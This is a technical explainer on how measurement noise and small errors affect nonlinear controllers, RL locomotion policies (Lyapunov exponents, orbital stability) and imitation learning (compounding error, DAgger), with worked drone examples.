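A nonlinear controller can have several rest points, and then a brief error can have a permanent effect. Suppose a drone hovers on either side of a pillar, 1 metre to the left or 1 metre to the right of the centre line. With $y_t$ as its sideways position and $z_t$ as the reading of it,

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.5(z_t - z_t^3)$$

With accurate readings, any start between 0 and 1 leads to +1 and any start between −1 and 0 leads to −1. The centre line is also a rest point, but an unstable one. Near it, the gap between two paths grows by about half at every step.

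The drone starts both runs at 0.05, slightly to the left. In one run, all the readings are accurate. In the other, the first reading is 0.2 too low and the rest are accurate.

| Step | Accurate readings | First reading 0.2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.075 | −0.023 |
| 4 | 0.249 | −0.079 |
| 7 | 0.714 | −0.261 |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.737 |
| 13 | 1.000 | −1.000 |

One bad reading moves the drone's final position by 2 metres, ten times the error in the reading. Anyone who looked only at the end of the run would see a drone at rest in a normal position.

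*A remark on the converging-input converging-state property* defines a rest point's domain of attraction as the set of starts from which the state reaches that point. In the example, the reading error pushes the drone out of one domain and into the other. This takes an error of about 0.15 from a start of 0.05, and about 0.003 from a start of 0.001. The closer the start is to the boundary, the smaller the error needed, but the two destinations are still 2 metres apart. No $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero with the disturbance can bound that distance, so the loop isn't incrementally stable across the boundary, even though each destination is asymptotically stable.

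An error's timing matters as much as its size. If the same error of 0.2 comes after the drone has settled at +1, the drone moves to 1.14 and two steps later is back within 2 millimetres of +1. So a local form of incremental stability can still hold for small disturbances within one domain, and the main theorem in *TaSIL* requires only this local form.

### Chaos within bounds

Some systems stay within a bounded region without ever settling. If two runs start from almost the same state, the gap between them can grow exponentially until it is about as large as the region itself. If $g_t$ is the size of the gap after $t$ steps, the maximal Lyapunov exponent is the gap's average exponential growth rate over a long run, for a vanishingly small starting gap:

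$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(\lim_{g_0\to 0}\frac{\ln(g_t/g_0)}{t}\Big)$$

If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 per step, a tiny gap grows by about 10% each step and doubles every seven steps. If $\lambda_1$ is negative, the gap closes.

A system with $N$ state variables has $N$ Lyapunov exponents. As time passes, a tiny ball of possible starting states stretches in some directions and shrinks in others. The maximal exponent is the growth rate of the ball's longest axis, and the sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of its volume.

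| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Nearby paths converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaos: nearby paths separate but stay in a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby paths separate without limit |

A negative sum doesn't prove that the state is bounded. If one variable doubles at every step while another shrinks to a quarter of its value, the volume shrinks but the first variable grows forever. The middle row therefore relies on other evidence that the state is bounded.

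*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured these exponents for policies from three training algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn from stored experience, while Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the environment and uses it to train the policy. The seven simulated tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged cheetah model run. The first three tasks have four state variables each, and the others have 18.

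Young and Pugeault trained each algorithm three times on each task. They changed each state variable by $10^{-4}$ and tracked the gaps between the original and changed trajectories for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states, rescaling the gaps every ten steps so that growth didn't level off. On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative maximal exponents, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three algorithms produced chaos on all four walker and cheetah tasks, even though their policies scored well.

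A controller that took no action had a maximal exponent of zero on every task, and Young and Pugeault conclude that the trained policies directly influence the sensitivity. But an unpowered walker presumably collapses and lies on the floor, so for walking tasks the comparison can't separate the effect of a particular policy from the effect of walking at all.

One experiment changed the starting angle of a simulated walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The SAC policy and the simulation were both deterministic, so nothing else differed between runs. After 50 steps the runs had separated significantly, and their total rewards also varied significantly.

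Chaos also makes the loop sensitive to changes in its own weights, so Lippi's formula no longer applies. Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang, Herbert and Gao that, in general, the total discounted reward is guaranteed to change at most in proportion to a change in the policy only if $\lambda_1 < -\ln\gamma$, where $\gamma$ here is the discount factor from reinforcement learning. SAC and TD3 use $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives a threshold of about 0.01. When $\lambda_1$ is above this threshold, a single small training update can change the total reward greatly.

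### When do separate paths mean different behaviour?

Young and Pugeault conclude that small sensor errors make the long-term behaviour of these policies unpredictable, so nobody can guarantee that the policies will be safe and reliable. Their Lyapunov exponents support the claim that the robot's exact state is unpredictable in the long term, but it is less clear whether its behaviour changes in a way that matters.

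Suppose two robots walk with the same gait, but one is half a stride behind the other. When one robot's left hip is 30 degrees forward, the other's is 30 degrees back. Their left hip angles differ by 60 degrees at that moment, but both robots walk equally well.

Manchester and Slotine (2012), in *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle*, point out that a repeating motion with no outside clock, even a perfectly regular gait, can never be asymptotically stable, because a copy that starts further along the cycle stays ahead forever. The appropriate property is orbital stability, in which the state returns to the same cycle but not necessarily to the same point on it at the same time.

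*Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes a test for orbital stability in a walking robot. The test compares states once per stride, for instance whenever a certain foot lands. A function called the Poincaré return map takes the state at one landing to the state at the next. If every eigenvalue of its linear approximation has a magnitude below 1, small deviations shrink from stride to stride and the gait is stable, even if the robot is behind its original timing.

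However, being out of step doesn't fully explain the results. A lag gives an exponent of zero whether it stays constant or grows at a steady rate. A positive exponent means that small differences multiply, so the strides themselves must vary irregularly. This irregularity may still be acceptable, since *Does variability of footfall kinematics correlate with dynamic stability of the centre of mass during walking?* describes ordinary human walking as aperiodic and chaotic.

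Rewards show more directly whether the difference matters. On the three simple tasks, Dreamer V3's states diverged, but its reward exponents were negative, meaning its rewards converged. The pole and cart kept moving differently within a region where every position scored well, so the policy was stable and successful without keeping to its intended path.

The reward exponents were positive on the walker and cheetah tasks, but this doesn't necessarily mean that performance suffered. If reward rises and falls within each stride, two good walkers that are out of step will receive different rewards at the same moment. Comparing total reward over a whole run avoids most of this problem. Young and Pugeault varied the size of a single initial perturbation to a SAC walker and found that some sizes led to much lower totals, although the policy did well on average. Some of the divergence therefore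 does reduce performance, but we can't distinguish it from a harmless change of step using the state exponent alone.

The surroundings matter too. On an empty floor it makes no difference which foot lands first, but on a staircase it might.

### Training the paths to stay together

Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by adding a penalty, or regulariser, to Dreamer V3's training. Dreamer V3's model predicts three plausible futures from one state, and the penalty is the variance among them, both in the predicted states and in the model's internal memory. This trains the policy to earn reward while keeping its possible futures close together.

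The table gives the results without and with the penalty. The last column, calculated from the exponents, shows how long a gap of $10^{-4}$ would take to grow to 1 if it kept growing at the rate given by the exponent.

| Task | Total reward | Maximal exponent | Steps to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 → 880.5 | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 283 → never |
| Cartpole balance | 978.6 → 970.5 | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 370 → 399 |
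| Cartpole swing-up | 781.4 → 866.4 | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 618 → 392 |
| Walker stand | 973.0 → 961.6 | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 55 → 141 |
| Walker walk | 948.6 → 950.7 | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 57 → 66 |
| Walker run | 646.3 → 698.4 | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 68 → 83 |
| Cheetah run | 737.7 → 675.2 | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 273 → 325 |

The penalty made one task stable, slowed the divergence in five and sped it up in one. For a walking robot, it delayed the divergence by only nine steps.

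Young and Pugeault also added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 1, to every observation in the six tasks other than the point mass. The penalty significantly improved rewards in four of them and made little difference in the other two, walker stand and cheetah run. These gains don't closely match the changes in the exponents. Walker stand's exponent fell the most of the six, but its reward under noise didn't clearly improve, while cartpole swing-up's reward improved even though its exponent rose. With three training runs per task, this evidence is only suggestive, but the penalty may help for some reason other than reducing chaos, such as steering the policy away from states that its model predicts badly.

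*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) attributes the chaos partly to the reward function. The standard reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for controlling the humanoid's other state variables, such as the positions of its arms, so small differences in them can grow.

Their remedy is to give a trained policy a path to follow. They run it from 128 starting states, keep the run with the highest reward as a reference, and then train the policy further with a different reward. At each step, the method finds the reference observation nearest to the current one and takes the one after it as the target. If the robot's next observation is a distance $d$ from that target, the reward is

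$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{(\kappa d)^2 + 1}$$

With $\kappa$ set to $\sqrt{17/3}$, the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The target depends on where the robot is in the cycle, not on elapsed time, so the method doesn't penalise a robot simply for running late.

For SAC policies, the effect was much larger than with the earlier penalty. The exponent for humanoid walking fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034. A gap that grows 10,000-fold in 48 steps at the first rate would take about 2,700 steps at the second, longer than the 1,000-step test. Total reward rose slightly, from 919.6 to 939.7. Young and Pugeault report that the original humanoid policies often fell over because of their unstable dynamics. The exponents for the SAC walkers also fell, by a factor of 8 to 14.

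These exponents are still positive, but a walking robot's exponent may not be able to fall below zero. On flat ground, a robot that starts a centimetre further forward stays a centimetre further forward, unless its policy responds to its absolute position. One would expect an exponent close to zero from a regular gait whose timing can shift earlier or later.

The method worked less well with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Most exponents fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2, and the one for the walking task rose slightly. The PPO humanoids had hardly learned their tasks to begin with, and their rewards fell further. Young and Pugeault also warn that the method may fail if the robot starts far from the states in the reference runs, if the reference path is itself hard to stabilise, or if the observations leave out important parts of the state.

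Some trained policies don't show this sensitivity. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied policies with an internal memory on simple video games and mazes. After a few attempts at the same task, the policies settled into repeating cycles. When the researchers disturbed the environment or the memory, the paths soon returned to the cycle. A finite-time version of the Lyapunov exponent was mostly negative for the trained policies and positive for untrained networks.

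Training a neural network to act therefore doesn't always produce chaos. But paths can converge more easily in these tasks than in walking, where the robot isn't reset between strides. Here, the environment returns the agent to the start after each attempt, which erases any physical difference between two runs and leaves only the difference in memory.

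## How can noise that averages to zero shift the average path?

A drone's position sensor can be right on average and still leave the drone hovering in the wrong place. If the policy is linear, sensor errors that average to zero produce command errors that also average to zero. If the policy's response is curved or its output has a limit, a reading that is too high may change the command less than one that is too low by the same amount. The command errors then don't cancel, and the difference pushes the drone in one direction on average.

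### The effective policy

In the true state $s$, the policy acts on the reading $s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The effective policy is the average action that results:

$$\bar\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\pi(s+\varepsilon)]$$

Suppose a drone brakes with a force equal to the square of its speed reading. At 3 metres per second, an exact reading gives a force of 9. If the sensor instead reads 2 half the time and 4 the other half, the readings still average 3. But the force is then either 4 or 16, which averages 10, so the drone brakes too hard on average.

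For small noise in one dimension, a Taylor expansion gives the size of the change:

$$\pi(s+\varepsilon) \approx \pi(s) + \pi'(s)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi''(s)\,\varepsilon^2$$

The average of $\varepsilon$ is zero and the average of $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance $\sigma^2$, so

$$\bar\pi(s) \approx \pi(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\pi''(s)$$

In the braking example, $\sigma = 1$ and $\pi'' = 2$, which gives the extra force of 1.

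A linear policy has $\pi'' = 0$, so zero-mean noise leaves its average action unchanged. If the system it controls is also linear, the average path is the same as the path without noise. *Response of Linear Plant/Nonlinear Instrumentation Systems with respect to Stochastic Inputs* (Lee, 2022) likewise states that with linear dynamics, zero-mean measurement noise causes only zero-mean fluctuations.

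The approximation works when the slope of the policy changes little over the range of the noise. It can fail badly for a ReLU network with a single input. Within each straight segment of its output $\pi''$ is zero, so the formula predicts no shift at all. But some readings fall beyond the next corner, where the slope is different. If the slope increases by $c$ at a corner a distance $d$ away, Gaussian noise changes the average action by

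$$c\,\sigma\left[\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\right) - \tfrac{d}{\sigma}\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. Exactly at the corner, the change is about $0.4c\sigma$. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the change there, whereas on a smooth curve it roughly quadruples it.

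### A drone in a steady wind

Saturation creates corners of this kind even in a simple controller. Suppose a drone is trying to hover on a line while a wind pushes it sideways at 0.8 metres per second. Its distance from the line is $x$, in metres. The policy commands a speed of −5 times the reading, but the drone can manage at most 1 metre per second in either direction:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.8 + u, \qquad u = \mathrm{clip}\big(-5(x+n),\,-1,\,1\big)$$

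With clean readings, the drone comes to rest where $-5x = -0.8$, at 0.16 metres. Noisy readings add a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, drawn independently at each short time step. At $x = 0.16$, the command before clipping still averages −0.8, but its standard deviation is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$.

In 42.07% of steps the command is below −1, and the limit turns it into exactly −1. In 3.59% it is above 1 and becomes 1. The remaining commands pass through unchanged and contribute −0.1226 to the average. The total is

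$$\bar u = -0.4207 + 0.0359 - 0.1226 \approx -0.507$$

Noise often makes the controller command more force against the wind than the drone can produce. The excess has no effect, so it can't offset the steps in which the command is too weak. On average the drone pushes back at 0.51 metres per second instead of 0.8, so the wind carries it outwards.

The same calculation at any position, with $m = 5x$ and $G(z) = z\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)$, gives

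$$\bar u(x) = 1 - G(m+1) + G(m-1)$$

| True position (m) | Action with clean readings (m/s) | Average action with noise (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| 0.16 | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.61 |
| 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| 0.40 | −1.00 | −0.92 |

The average action balances the wind at $x \approx 0.30$, so the noise moves the drone's average position by 14 centimetres. The shift depends strongly on how close the drone is to its limit. Halving either the noise or the wind alone reduces the shift to about 4 centimetres, while doubling the noise increases it to 37.

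The averaged loop is still stable. The effective policy always pushes harder the further out the drone is, so there is only one rest point, and the averaged path reaches it from any start. Near that point the effective policy has a slope of −1.5, compared with −5 for the clean policy at its own rest point, so a small deviation takes 0.45 seconds to halve instead of 0.14. The shift is consistent with input-to-state stability, which bounds the drone's distance from its clean rest point but doesn't require its average position to be there.

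If the wind stops, the drone's average position returns to the line, because high and low readings are equally likely to hit the limits and the lost force is the same on both sides. The noise still weakens the response. At $x = 0$, the command lies between the limits 68% of the time, and a small change in position alters the action only then. The effective gain, or strength of correction, therefore falls from 5 to 3.4, and a small deviation takes 0.20 seconds to halve instead of 0.14. A test in still air would show a slightly sluggish drone in the right place, so it would not reveal the 14-centimetre error in wind.

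### Policies that switch

Some policies choose between separate actions. The drone that avoids a pillar, for instance, moves left at 1 metre per second when its reading is left of the centre line, and right at the same speed otherwise. If the drone is 0.1 metres left of the line and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, 16% of readings fall on the wrong side. The average action is then $0.84 - 0.16 = 0.68$ metres per second to the left.

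The effective policy at offset $y$ is $2\Phi(y/\sigma) - 1$, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. It is zero at the centre line, which helps explain the collision in the simulation by de Priester and colleagues, where the vehicle started on that line.

The effect of the 16% on the path depends on how long each error lasts. If the drone takes 100 independent readings a second, each wrong reading moves it only a centimetre back towards the line. Several wrong readings in a row are unlikely, and become even less likely as the drone moves away from the line, so it almost always passes on the left. But if one error lasts for the whole crossing, 16% of drones pass on the right, and the average of all the flights may be a path that no drone took.

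In *Influence of measurement noises and control saturation on steady state error*, Gessing (2010) analysed a related problem in relay systems, which switch between fixed commands, by calculating the mean command under measurement noise.

### Noise-induced tracking error

Control engineers call the shift noise-induced tracking error. *Analyzing noise-induced tracking errors in control systems with saturation* (Lee, Ossareh and Eun, 2021) defines it as the tracking error of the average output when zero-mean measurement noise enters a feedback loop with nonlinear sensors or actuators. Eun and Hamby described it in 2014 in systems with saturating actuators and a common safeguard called anti-windup.

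The safeguard is part of many PI controllers, a standard industrial type. A PI controller adds a term proportional to the current error, like the one in the drone's policy, to an integral term that keeps growing for as long as the error lasts. With clean readings, the integral would remove the drone's 16-centimetre offset by increasing the command until the drone was back on the line.

The integral causes trouble when the actuator is at its limit. It goes on growing although a larger command has no effect, and afterwards it takes a long time to shrink. Anti-windup drains the integral whenever the command exceeds the limit. In one common form, with $z = x + n$ as the reading, $v$ as the command before clipping and $J$ as the integral,

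$$v = -5z + J, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dt} = -k_i z + k_a\big(\mathrm{clip}(v) - v\big)$$

where $k_i$ sets how fast the integral grows and $k_a$ how strongly anti-windup drains it.

Noise sets off the safeguard even when the drone has enough power to hold its position. To balance the wind, the clipped command must average −0.8. As in the earlier example, this requires an average of about −1.49 before clipping. The difference of 0.69 keeps draining the integral, which settles only when

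$$\bar x \approx 0.69\,\frac{k_a}{k_i}$$

If $k_a$ is a fifth of $k_i$, the drone's average position is 14 centimetres from the line, whereas with clean readings it would hover exactly on the line. Removing anti-windup would eliminate the shift, because the integral could then settle only if the readings averaged zero. However, the drone would again recover slowly after a strong gust.

Glattfelder, Todtli and Schaufelberger (1999) had already found this kind of trade-off. Strong anti-windup tended to perform better after large disturbances but was more sensitive to high-frequency measurement noise, and they estimated the resulting steady error. Lee (2015), in *Study of Noise-Induced Tracking Error Phenomenon in Systems with Anti-windups*, showed that the error could occur with every general type of anti-windup considered, and with uniformly distributed as well as Gaussian noise.

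The effect also appears in hardware. A processor's thermal controller keeps the chip near a target temperature by limiting how hard the chip works. Kim, Park and colleagues (2015), in *When thermal control meets sensor noise*, found that even small zero-mean noise in the temperature sensor could cause a significant steady error in the chip's temperature, and that an intuitive fix did not work. They tested their own remedy in simulation. *Analysis and elimination of noise-induced temperature error in processor thermal control* (2020) reported the error in experiments and derived a formula for it from the noise statistics and the system's parameters.

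Cancelling the wind by another method doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A disturbance observer estimates an outside force by comparing how the system moves with how it should have moved, then adds a command to oppose that force. Na, Jo and Eun (2019), in *Performance degradation due to measurement noise in control systems with disturbance observers*, found that zero-mean noise also caused loss of tracking in these systems when the actuator saturated, and confirmed it on an electric motor. Lee's 2022 thesis shows that sensor saturation can also produce a tracking error.

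### When averaging works

The drone calculation replaced the noisy action with its average at each position. This method, called stochastic averaging, is accurate when the noise changes much faster than the system does. In that case, the drone receives many independent errors before it has moved far, so its motion depends mainly on their average effect.

The corners in a clipped policy don't prevent this. *Multivariable Gradient-Based Extremum Seeking Control with Saturation Constraints* (2025) sets out the theory for periodic disturbances. The equations must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the state changes the motion by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. They don't have to be smooth, so the result covers saturation. A ReLU network is also Lipschitz continuous, but a policy that jumps between two actions isn't and needs a more general theorem. Random noise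 needs a separate version of the theory, based on the same idea.

Lee and colleagues note that averaging gives exact results only in the limit of infinitely fast noise, and that engineers can't readily use the theory to work out how fast the noise must be for the results to be accurate enough. They instead used stochastic linearization, which works for noise of any speed.

Stochastic linearization replaces the nonlinear part of the loop with the straight line that fits it best, on average, over the inputs it actually receives. Let $v$ be the Gaussian input to a function $f$, and $v_0$ its fluctuation around the mean. Brahma and Ossareh (2018), in *Stochastic Linearization of Multivariate Nonlinearities*, give the line that minimises the mean squared error:

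$$f(v) \approx M + N v_0, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[f(v)], \qquad N = \mathbb{E}[f'(v)]$$

The average output $M$ determines where the loop settles, and the gain $N$ determines how strongly it responds to fluctuations. For a clipped command, $f'$ is 1 between the limits and 0 outside them, so $N$ is the probability that the command is not saturated. For the drone, this probability is 68% in still air and 31% in the wind at 0.30 metres.

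An ordinary linearization uses the slope at a single point. Here that slope is 1 or 0, depending on which side of the corner the point lies, so the linearization misses the effect of the noise.

$N$ depends on the spread of the command, which depends on how the loop responds and therefore on $N$, so engineers solve for both together. *Saturated Root Locus*, by Ching, Kabamba and Meerkov, gives an example in which a controller with a gain of 5 follows a randomly moving target, but its actuator saturates at 0.05. The equivalent gain is about 0.04. The method predicts a tracking error with a standard deviation of 0.999, and simulation gave 0.986.

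Ching and colleagues report that the two standard deviations usually differ by less than 10%. Brahma and Ossareh also found fairly high accuracy in a simulation study. They started with 3,000 randomly chosen systems and rejected about 18% as impractical. However, the 10% figure applies to the spread of the error, and an estimate of its average could be more or less accurate.

### Fast noise and slow noise

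Real sensor errors often persist from one reading to the next. For example, a filter or a reflection may cause a position estimate to drift for several seconds. Stochastic linearization estimates how such correlated noise affects the drone in the wind.

Suppose the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, but the correlation between two errors decays as $e^{-\omega t}$ with the time $t$ between them. The average persistence of an error is then $1/\omega$. In the linearized loop, the standard deviation of the reading around its mean is

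$$\sigma_z = 0.2\sqrt{\frac{\omega}{\omega + 5N}}$$

Solving this together with the equations for $M$ and $N$ gives the following estimates. The last column is the standard deviation of the drone's true position around its average.

| Persistence of an error | Average position (m) | Wander around it (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 s | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 s | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 5 s | 0.17 | 0.20 |

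Slow noise hardly changes the average position. Each error acts like a temporary sensor bias, and the drone has time to move until the command returns to −0.8, so the command seldom reaches its limit. Over a long flight, these biases average out. With fast noise, the drone can't move quickly enough to cancel the errors, so the command still contains the full error when the limit is applied.

Slow noise still makes the drone wander by about 20 centimetres, which could matter more on a single flight than a steady 14-centimetre shift.

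The estimates for correlated noise are rougher than those for fast noise because the method assumes that the command follows a symmetrical bell curve. The drone can move outwards at up to 1.8 metres per second when errors make it steer with the wind, but it can return at only 0.2, so it is far out more often than far in. Lee and colleagues proved that the two methods' results agree as the noise bandwidth approaches infinity, which is the limit of fast noise.

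### The cost of filtering

A filter that averages the readings before they reach the policy can remove most of the shift. If the drone takes 100 independent readings a second and acts on the mean of the latest 25, the noise falls from 0.2 metres to 0.04. The average position is then 0.164 metres, less than half a centimetre from the clean rest point.

The drone's inertia also smooths out rapid changes, but only after the limit has cut off the larger commands. This smoothing makes the flight look steadier but doesn't restore the missing force.

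Averaging 25 readings delays the position estimate by 0.12 seconds on average, which makes the drone overshoot when it corrects a deviation. A window longer than about one second would make the clean loop unstable near its rest point. The engineer has therefore traded an error in position for a risk of instability, although the original noisy loop was stable.

*Mitigating noise-induced tracking loss in PI controlled systems with saturating actuators* (2019) warns that a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes, affects both the system's stability and its response to a new target. It proposes using an observer instead, which runs a model of the system alongside the real one and corrects the model's state with each measurement. Engineers can then design the filtering separately from the controller, provided they have a good enough model.

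Other remedies change the controller. Lee's 2015 thesis proposes a proportional gain that varies with time to remove the effect of the noise, and an artificial limit in the software, called a virtual saturation. Kim and colleagues used a virtual saturation for processors, but according to *A Novel Mitigation Method for Noise-Induced Temperature Error in CPU Thermal Control* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020), that solution makes the response sluggish and requires knowing the exact noise level.

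### Would a trained policy shift too?

These experiments used conventional controllers. The definition of the effective policy also applies to a neural network, but the size of the shift depends on where the network bends and whether the noise reaches those bends.

Trained policies often choose actions near the limits of their allowed range. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues examined policies for simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. The policies could choose any action within a range, but many consistently used the extremes, especially on the walking tasks. The researchers then trained policies that could use only the two extremes in each action dimension, which is known as bang-bang control. These policies generally performed about as well as the originals across four training algorithms.

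Reward can favour extreme actions. Over a short time, the benefit of an action $a$ between −1 and 1 is often close to $ca$, where $c$ depends on the state. If the reward doesn't penalise effort, the best action is 1 when $c$ is positive and −1 when $c$ is negative. With an effort penalty of $a^2$, the net benefit is about $ca - a^2$, and the best action is $c/2$ as long as that is within the limits.

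A bang-bang policy would be more sensitive to noise in the wind example than the clipped one. With clean readings, it would switch rapidly and keep the drone on the line. With noise of 0.2 metres, it must push against the wind 90% of the time to average −0.8. That requires $\Phi(x/0.2) = 0.9$, so the drone hovers 0.26 metres from the line. The same noise moves the drone by 0.14 metres under the clipped policy.

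But a policy at its limit isn't always near a corner. If the drone is 2 metres from the line, noise of 0.2 metres almost never changes the command, so the effective policy is nearly the same as the clean one. Seyde and colleagues also found that the policy for swinging up a pole used extreme actions during the swing and actions near zero while balancing, so noise might affect the two phases differently.

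They did test sensor noise, along with delays and missing readings, and found that bang-bang and ordinary policies kept similar shares of their original scores. They suggest that the robots' dynamics smooth out the abrupt commands. However, the scores don't measure whether the average path moved. A walking robot could drift to one side and still earn full reward for its speed. It is therefore an inference that noise shifts the average path of trained policies in the same way as it does for conventional controllers.

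Penalising effort reduces the use of extreme actions. But in experiments by Seyde and colleagues, penalties made gaits only slightly more robust and sometimes lowered performance on the original task. When rewards were rare, a penalty could also stop a policy from exploring enough to learn the task.

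## Why do small errors carry an imitating policy away from its demonstrations?

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a van by copying a human driver. The driver stayed close to the path, so the network didn't learn how to return to it. An imitating policy can drift away from its demonstrations even with perfect sensors, because it never copies the expert exactly. In what researchers call compounding error, each small error moves the vehicle into a less familiar position, where the next error may be larger.

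### How fast errors add up

Suppose a drone crosses a hall in $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the states the human pilot visited, a cloned policy picks a different action from the pilot's with average probability $\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the cloned policy's expected total cost exceeds the pilot's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this result.

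Until its first mistake, the policy flies as the pilot would, so its error rate on the demonstrations still applies. After a mistake, the drone may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability of a mistake at step $t$ on the pilot's path, then

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

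With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound on the expected cost is 10, compared with $T\varepsilon = 0.1$ if each mistake affected only its own step. The cost reaches the bound only if all the mistakes come at the first step, so that a tenth of flights go wrong immediately and stay wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the cost is about 5. In both cases it grows with the square of the flight's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the cost.

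Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which errors do grow this fast. A network predicts a sequence, and in use it takes each prediction as its next input. Its expected number of mistakes follows the same formula as for a machine that copies a single bit, where one wrong flip persists until another reverses it. With the same numbers, the machine gets 4.7 of 100 steps wrong on average.

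### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect the missing examples. It first trains a policy on the pilot's flights, then lets that policy fly and records the states it reaches. The pilot labels each state with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats the process. In early rounds the pilot can take some of the actions, because a poor policy may visit states that a better one would never reach.

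To see what this gains, let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Compare a flight in which the policy hands over to the expert after $t$ steps with one in which it hands over after $t+1$. They differ in one action, so their expected costs differ by at most $u$ times the probability that this action is wrong. Adding up $T$ such changes turns the expert's flight into the policy's, and the bound becomes

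$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states visited during training, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. If the pilot can recover from any mistake at a cost of 2, the part of the bound that depends on the error rate is 0.2 in the example instead of 10.

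The advantage disappears if recovery is impossible, as when the drone has hit a pillar, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$. The error $\varepsilon_N$ may also be higher than $\varepsilon$, since one network has to fit a wider range of states. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who can keep labelling new states.

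### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The bounds so far treat each action as right or wrong. But a network almost never exactly matches a real-valued action, such as a steering angle, so it is more natural to measure the size of the mismatch. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that even tiny mismatches can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$.

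This can happen although the plant, meaning the system without its controller, is stable, and so is its closed loop with the expert. Both satisfy a strong form of incremental stability, in which the effects of a disturbance fade exponentially. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The imitator responds only to the current state, its average action varies smoothly, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. For every training method that produces such imitators, some system in the family that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed gives an expected extra cost of at least

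$$C\,\min\!\left(1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the order of error achievable on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations, $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the imitator can be, and $C$ is a constant. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

When the expert's control loop is stable, it limits the effect of a disturbance of a given size. But an imitator's error can grow as the state moves away from the demonstrations, and the larger error then pushes the state further away.

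### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need different corrections. With one choice of their parameter, the state has coordinates $x$ and $y$, and the policy adds $u$ to $x$ and $w$ to $y$ at each step:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $1.4x + 0.6y + u$ | $-0.9x + 0.6y + u$ |
| Next $y$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y + w$ | $0.2y + w$ |
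| Expert's $u$ | $-1.4x - 0.6y$ | $0.9x - 0.6y$ |
| Expert's $w$ | $0.6x$ | $0$ |

Both systems settle at zero without any control. In system A, $x$ would grow by 40% per step on its own, but a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and a negative $y$ pulls $x$ back. The experts make both systems settle faster by bringing $x$ to zero in one step and shrinking $y$ to a fifth of its value at every step.

Suppose the demonstrations start with $x = 0$. In both systems, $x$ stays at zero and the expert's action is $u = -0.6y$ and $w = 0$. The recordings are therefore the same, and no learner can tell from them which system it will control.

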